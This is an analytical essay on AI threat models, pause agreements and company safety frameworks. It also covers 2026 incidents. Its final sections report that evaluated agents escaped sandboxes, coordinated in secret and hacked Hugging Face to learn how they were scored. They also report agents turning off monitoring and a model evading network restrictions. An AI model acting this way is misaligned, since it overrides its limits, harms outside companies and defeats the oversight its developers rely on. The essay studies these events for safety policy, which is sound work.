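The longer the pause lasts, the less time a rival would need to catch up by cheating, even if everyone has complied until then. The leader's AI stays at the same level, but both countries go on building data centres. A rival that begins to cheat in the second year therefore has far more computing power than one that begins in the first month, and the same gap to close.

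| Months into the pause | Months the rival needs to catch up | Monitoring cost for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation can therefore last until month 18.9 of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, after which a cheating country could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never begins, because deterring a violation would cost 1.72 from the first day.

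A two-month delay between finding a violation and restarting brings the date forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9, and so does computing power that doubles every three months. If the countries also verify that both do the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. But doubling the takeoff from 18 months to 36 moves the date only to month 19.1. For someone who wants to know how long a pause can hold, the cost of monitoring and the time to respond are therefore strategic parameters, and takeoff speed hardly is. (It still affects how much the pause achieves: a 36-month joint pause leaves a risk of 10.3% with the slower takeoff, compared with 2.3%.)

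### How much weight the dates can bear

The values of 1 and 4 matter a great deal, but Gan calls them illustrative and says that no evidence guides them. The risks of 10% and 40% in the agreement game are also much less extreme than those in his equation, where a 36-month joint pause carries a 2.3% risk and a race 80%. When he puts the equation's figures into the game, the leader would at first rather let a rival cheat than restart such a deadly race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, so cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

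Deterrence in this sense also offers limited protection. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating not worthwhile on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring at the start, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it. The model also assumes a country has lost once a cheating rival overtakes it, but in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months after such a violation still reaches the second milestone first.

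The example differs from Plan A in several ways, and the differences do not all have the same effect. Gan's pause begins at the automated coder, while Plan A's begins at the far end of his scale, when AI outperforms the best experts. Plan A would last five years and would deliberately let other countries catch up, which leaves less time to respond. A rival six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at Gan's main monitoring cost.

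On the other hand, Gan lets a cheating country run its normal research programme in secret. If inspectors had found 98.5% of the chips, the country could use only a small part of its computing power and would take longer. He also leaves out the destruction of new data centres, which is meant to cancel the advantage of waiting.

His paper is a working paper. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself. The reasoning behind month 18.9 is more dependable than the date itself, which is not a forecast of when a treaty would collapse. If computing power grows during a pause and nothing offsets it, a level of inspection that is enough at the start will not be enough later. Negotiators could respond by making inspections stricter each year or by agreeing on an earlier restart.

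### Critics of Plan A

Tom Davidson raised a similar concern without equations. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports his objection that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", meaning computing power that companies are barred from using to improve AI but could redirect at once if the deal collapsed. The authors proposed destroying new data centres for this reason. They also take seriously a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which might be easier to enforce. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, which supports that version. However, Plan A relies on that growth for much of its wealth and for the enormous number of AI researchers meant to solve alignment.

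Others think the plan calls for monitoring the wrong thing. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that inspectors can count chips but cannot stop someone from discovering an algorithm that makes modest computers dangerous, and that publishing all research would spread such a discovery everywhere. An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant said that if only the two governments knew of the algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. Secrecy would delay the algorithm's spread to others, but the two governments would still be tempted to cheat.

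Some critics want a longer halt, as MIRI does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, and concedes that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections might leak sensitive information. A reader of Plan A suggested going further by destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and could negotiate again during that time.

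An author accepted that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but he was worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of legal AI, but it might be decisive in a world without any. The reader answered that governments willing to destroy their own factories would be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that spies would probably discover anyone who did. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether a broken treaty or a successful secret project is more likely. The first risk is a reason to want less computing power in the world, and the second is a reason to keep open projects ahead of secret ones.

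People who doubt the threat mainly see the drawbacks of a pause. Semafor reported that supporters of faster AI development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, and its writer compared the plan's cooperative world leaders to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo replied that the authors are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid its risks. Alexander adds that in the story, the world still cures cancer by 2035 despite the slowdown. He says that if AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan does not matter either way.

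A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten disagreed with that last point, arguing that slowing down would then delay useful inventions for no reason. The reader is right about the restrictions that begin in 2029, which would apply whether or not the danger was real. The case for them therefore depends on how likely a fast and dangerous takeoff is. The objection doesn't apply to the 2035 pause, which wouldn't happen if AI never reached the level that triggers it.

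The outcome also depends on who decides in each country. Another reader of the announcement objected that the argument for the deal covers its benefits to China but not to Xi Jinping and the people around him, who might lose power if ordinary citizens become rich and AI is widely available. Someone replied that losing the race to the United States would be worse for them. Gan's model has the same gap, because it uses a single set of values for each country. If the leaders who would sign the agreement gain less from it than their country does, they will pay less for monitoring, and cooperation will end sooner than month 18.9 or never begin.

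## Threat models in company policies and law, tested against the incidents of 2026

Plan A is still a proposal, but the large AI companies already have safety policies that turn threat models into rules about what a company may build and release. Such a rule has four parts: a threat, a capability threshold at which the threat becomes serious, an evaluation of whether a model has reached that threshold, and the safeguards then required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original rules as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft.

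### From a threat to a required safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a rule of this kind for cyberattacks. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold when it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

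| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| How this could cause severe harm | Attackers can carry out many more attacks of familiar kinds | A single actor could hack military or industrial systems |
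| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, protect it against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI writes the threat model, sets the threshold, tests whether a model has reached it and judges the results. The tests are automated, and OpenAI chooses a warning score for each one in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the results and can ask for slower checks, such as attempts by human experts or studies by outside laboratories. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A committee of the board oversees them.

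The tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a minimum, because people may later find better ways to use the model. Turning a score into an estimate of damage is as hard for a company as it was for Murray and colleagues.

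An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the High threshold for cyberattacks vague. It also objects that this threshold requires automation, because AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it can replace them. It calls the Critical threshold "extremely high".

### Which threats qualify

OpenAI sets binding thresholds only for threats that meet five criteria:

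- **Plausible:** someone can describe a causal path from the AI system to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can track how close a model is to making the harm possible.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing to prevent it from following.

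Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Political persuasion does not, because OpenAI thinks its harm falls short of severe, so the company handles it through its rules for users. The harm from nuclear weapons is severe enough, but OpenAI says nobody can fully study that threat without classified information.

OpenAI lists several threats that matter for loss of control only as "research categories", which it studies but has set no thresholds for. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to carry out long plans without human direction, and to undermine the safeguards around it. These categories still have some effect on the rules, because a model that reaches High or Critical in another area also needs a report on the safeguards against misalignment.

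Gradual disempowerment could meet the last criterion because it might become irreversible, but it is not measurable in OpenAI's sense. The harm depends on how millions of employers and voters use AI, so no test of a single model can track it. A race between companies is difficult to include for the same reason.

The measurability criterion makes practical sense, because a threshold without a test can't trigger anything. But it also means that the list partly reflects what OpenAI knows how to test, so a threat's absence from the list is poor evidence that the threat is small.

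### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

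In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became this capable. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on August 18, 2026. Much of the document dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 1, less than 17 months after OpenAI had published the threshold. Astra had earned a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts,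 it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The threshold requires this ability against "many" critical systems. OpenAI's published examples are a browser and an operating system, so it had to judge how well the results would apply to other systems, such as the controls of a power station. If it misjudged this, it erred on the side of caution. A finding of Critical delays a company's work and costs it money, so outsiders have less reason to doubt it than to doubt a finding that the model was harmless.

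The claim that Astra's safeguards were good enough deserves more scrutiny, because it allowed OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI considered two threats that start from the same capability. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

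Refusals alone would not be an adequate safeguard, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and getting one answer is not the same as completing an attack. OpenAI also monitors accounts and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

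It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28. Four days later it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when it had to start treating Astra as Critical and which safeguards counted as adequate. The online critique had already described the required level of assurance as unclear.

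### How wording moves a threshold

Under OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic relevant training make a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help.

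Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which is useful because the threat models have different steps. Many more people might try to make a known weapon, so it matters how much AI helps novices, and a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues provides direct evidence of this. Few people could develop a novel weapon, but doctors might have no treatment for it and inspectors might not know what to look for. A little help to a few specialists could therefore be more dangerous than a lot of help to many novices, and a trial with novices would not detect the help to specialists.

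Anthropic calls its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policy changes, the threshold used to concern help for teams with expert support and moderate resources. In version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout a novel weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without being able to replace the best specialists would seem to meet only the old description. If so, the threshold is now higher, although the threat is the same.

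A threshold can also be precise and still leave room for dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which had referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. METR later estimated the speed-up in benchmark scores at Anthropic at 1.5 to 2.8 times. Even if benchmark scores measured progress perfectly, this estimate would not settle whether the rate had doubled. A cautious company would act once the upper end of the range crossed the threshold, while one that waited for the lower end to cross it might act much later.

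### Pausing only with a lead

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stricter safeguards were in place. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

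The revision makes a strategic parameter, Anthropic's lead, part of the rule. With the same model and the same missing safeguards, Anthropic would pause if it were a year ahead but not if it were a week ahead. In its headline, Semafor described the company's aim as avoiding slower development. The general argument for such a condition is that a careful developer that pauses alone may give up its lead to a careless one and lose influence without making anyone safer.

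Gan's model gives some support to this argument. In the model, a leader that pauses alone makes the world much safer only if the danger ends when the first country finishes. But the model is about countries, and Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies.

The condition is most open to objection on this point. AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead. If every company requires a longer lead than that before it pauses, none will pause, even if all would prefer to stop together. Each company also has to judge its own lead, which outsiders cannot check, and has a financial interest in the answer.

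Criticism of Anthropic has grown since then. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, said in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before selling shares to the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

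OpenAI's framework has a different condition, based on a rival's safeguards instead of the size of the lead. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than its rival. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards reduce the total danger less when an equally dangerous system is already available elsewhere.

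These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If a rival blocked 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could lower its own figure from 90% to 61% and remain more protective. Only the condition about overall risk could then prevent the reduction, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for both conditions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and proposes principles for AI legislation. A company that refuses to pause alone can still support such a law, because it would bind competitors too.

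### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models identify the systemic risks, write scenarios that describe how each could lead to harm, model the risks, estimate their probability and severity, and decide whether they are acceptable.

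OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, publicly summarizes the company's approach and serves as its safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It brings back harmful manipulation and much of loss of control, for which the *Preparedness Framework* has no thresholds of its own.

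The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion of damage would therefore count as a systemic risk, but it would fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of three of the four risks. For the fourth, manipulation, it is still developing a method and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It sorts abilities into three tiers, and the highest tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to the Critical threshold. The tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

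When OpenAI accepts a risk, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. This could bring scenario analysis into the policy. For example, a company might accept a model's risk on the assumption that no rival will publish a similar model for a year, and then have to reconsider if a rival published one after a month.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By that date, AI systems under evaluation had broken into other companies.

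### The break-ins of July 2026

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, and no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

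METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

Anthropic then found that its own models had done something similar. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* says the company disclosed three incidents on July 30 in which Claude models reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission. According to Anadolu Agency, the incidents happened during misconfigured evaluations and dated back to April.

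OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

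According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. These claims don't depend on whether a model reached a capability threshold, so a company could follow its own policy and still lose a case like this.

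### What earlier threat models had anticipated

OpenAI's framework came close when it warned in 2025 that a model with High cyber abilities that could also carry out long plans by itself might get past sandboxes (isolated testing environments) and monitoring. That would make it harder for OpenAI to track and limit every other risk. The warning supports Bonta's claim that the general danger was foreseeable.

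But the framework required safeguards against this danger too late. Although OpenAI had to secure a High model during development, it had to guard against misalignment only before large-scale internal use. Evaluation happens earlier, and OpenAI had treated it as a way to measure the danger, overlooking that the model could also cause harm during the tests. Evaluation may be more dangerous than ordinary use, because testers remove refusals to see what the model can do. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

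The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published two months before the break-in, named the threat more directly. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls. However, the framework applied mainly to models OpenAI had released and covered internal use only in some cases.

The cyber models by Murray, Quarks and colleagues could not have included the break-in. They start with the number of human attackers, which was zero in this case, so the formula would give an expected harm of zero. This is not a mistake, because the researchers set out to model misuse. But a government that relied on those models alone would have overlooked the developers themselves as a source of attacks.

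The power-failure threat model has a similar gap. It includes testing only as a safeguard that might miss a wrong goal, and nobody outside the developer is in danger until the grid company installs the agent. An analyst should now add a branch in which the agent escapes during the test.

Stix and colleagues' advice to restrict what an AI system can reach holds up better, because it does not depend on knowing why an agent would misbehave. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack another company to learn how a test was scored, but a test environment with no working route to the internet would have stopped them.

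### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and the early results on Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and stricter isolation for code its models run.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the earlier agents had done. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placed tempting targets nearby. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate may not be zero. If a model makes no attempt in *n* independent tests, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 tests, that would be 3%, or 36 of 1,200 agents. Astra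 may also have recognised that the tests were simulations.

Despite the new controls, a model in training got around the network restrictions on September 20 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Boone, citing the lawsuit, reports that in early October OpenAI said it had discovered that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The framework had listed undermining safeguards as a research category 18 months earlier but had set no threshold for it.

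OpenAI paused while its rivals were close behind, which counts against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause alone. But the August pause lasted two weeks and the September one 11 days, both less than the two months by which a leading company might be ahead. So they are little evidence of whether a company would accept a pause long enough to lose its place.

OpenAI went further on September 28, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation, though OpenAI admits that new abilities make the same rigour hard to achieve.

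By November, OpenAI had moved its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other models try to break out of the training environment. A model needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can also stop a research project's output within 35 seconds of an order.

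Several layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. An agent that turns off its own monitoring disables the alert and delays the order to stop, so the 35 seconds may not begin until much later.

OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders check some of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to its internal models and systems. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI will still decide how to respond to an unfavourable report.

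Anthropic has improved one of its tests for a different threat, biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company built an automated system that searches for ways around its filters for such weapons. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as hundreds of outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme could find together. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

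### How far the incidents bear on catastrophic threats

The break-ins showed that AI agents can leave a test environment, work together without permission and attack an outside company with no person directing them, which earlier threat models had left as an open question. Analysts should therefore raise their estimates of the probability that an agent acts against instructions and gains unauthorised access. In Carlsmith's argument, the break-ins are evidence about whether systems in use will seek power against people's intentions. They are much weaker evidence about whether such behaviour would grow until people could no longer correct it.

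The number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many times something could have gone wrong. ITPro reports Bonta's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents. That would be alarming if companies had run a thousand tests, but if they had run ten million, it would mean that failures are rare and show up only because there are so many tests. The count also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic reported its own breaches, some of them months old, only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

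The incidents also do not show by themselves that alignment is hard. Poor isolation and a test that rewards hacking could produce a break-in even if better training would easily fix the problem. With invented numbers, incidents like these might have a 90% chance of occurring if alignment is hard and a 60% chance if it is easy. Someone who began with a 30% probability that alignment is hard should raise it to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. This would not change the decision in the earlier comparison between a pause and access limits, because the pause was already the better choice at any probability above 12%.

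People did regain control. The summer's incidents also fit Carlsmith's expectation that smaller accidents would come first and provoke a response, since companies paused training and rewrote rules, and a state went to court. But the agents in METR's account seem to have been seeking information about a test score, so stopping them is only weak evidence that people could stop agents that were trying to avoid being shut down.
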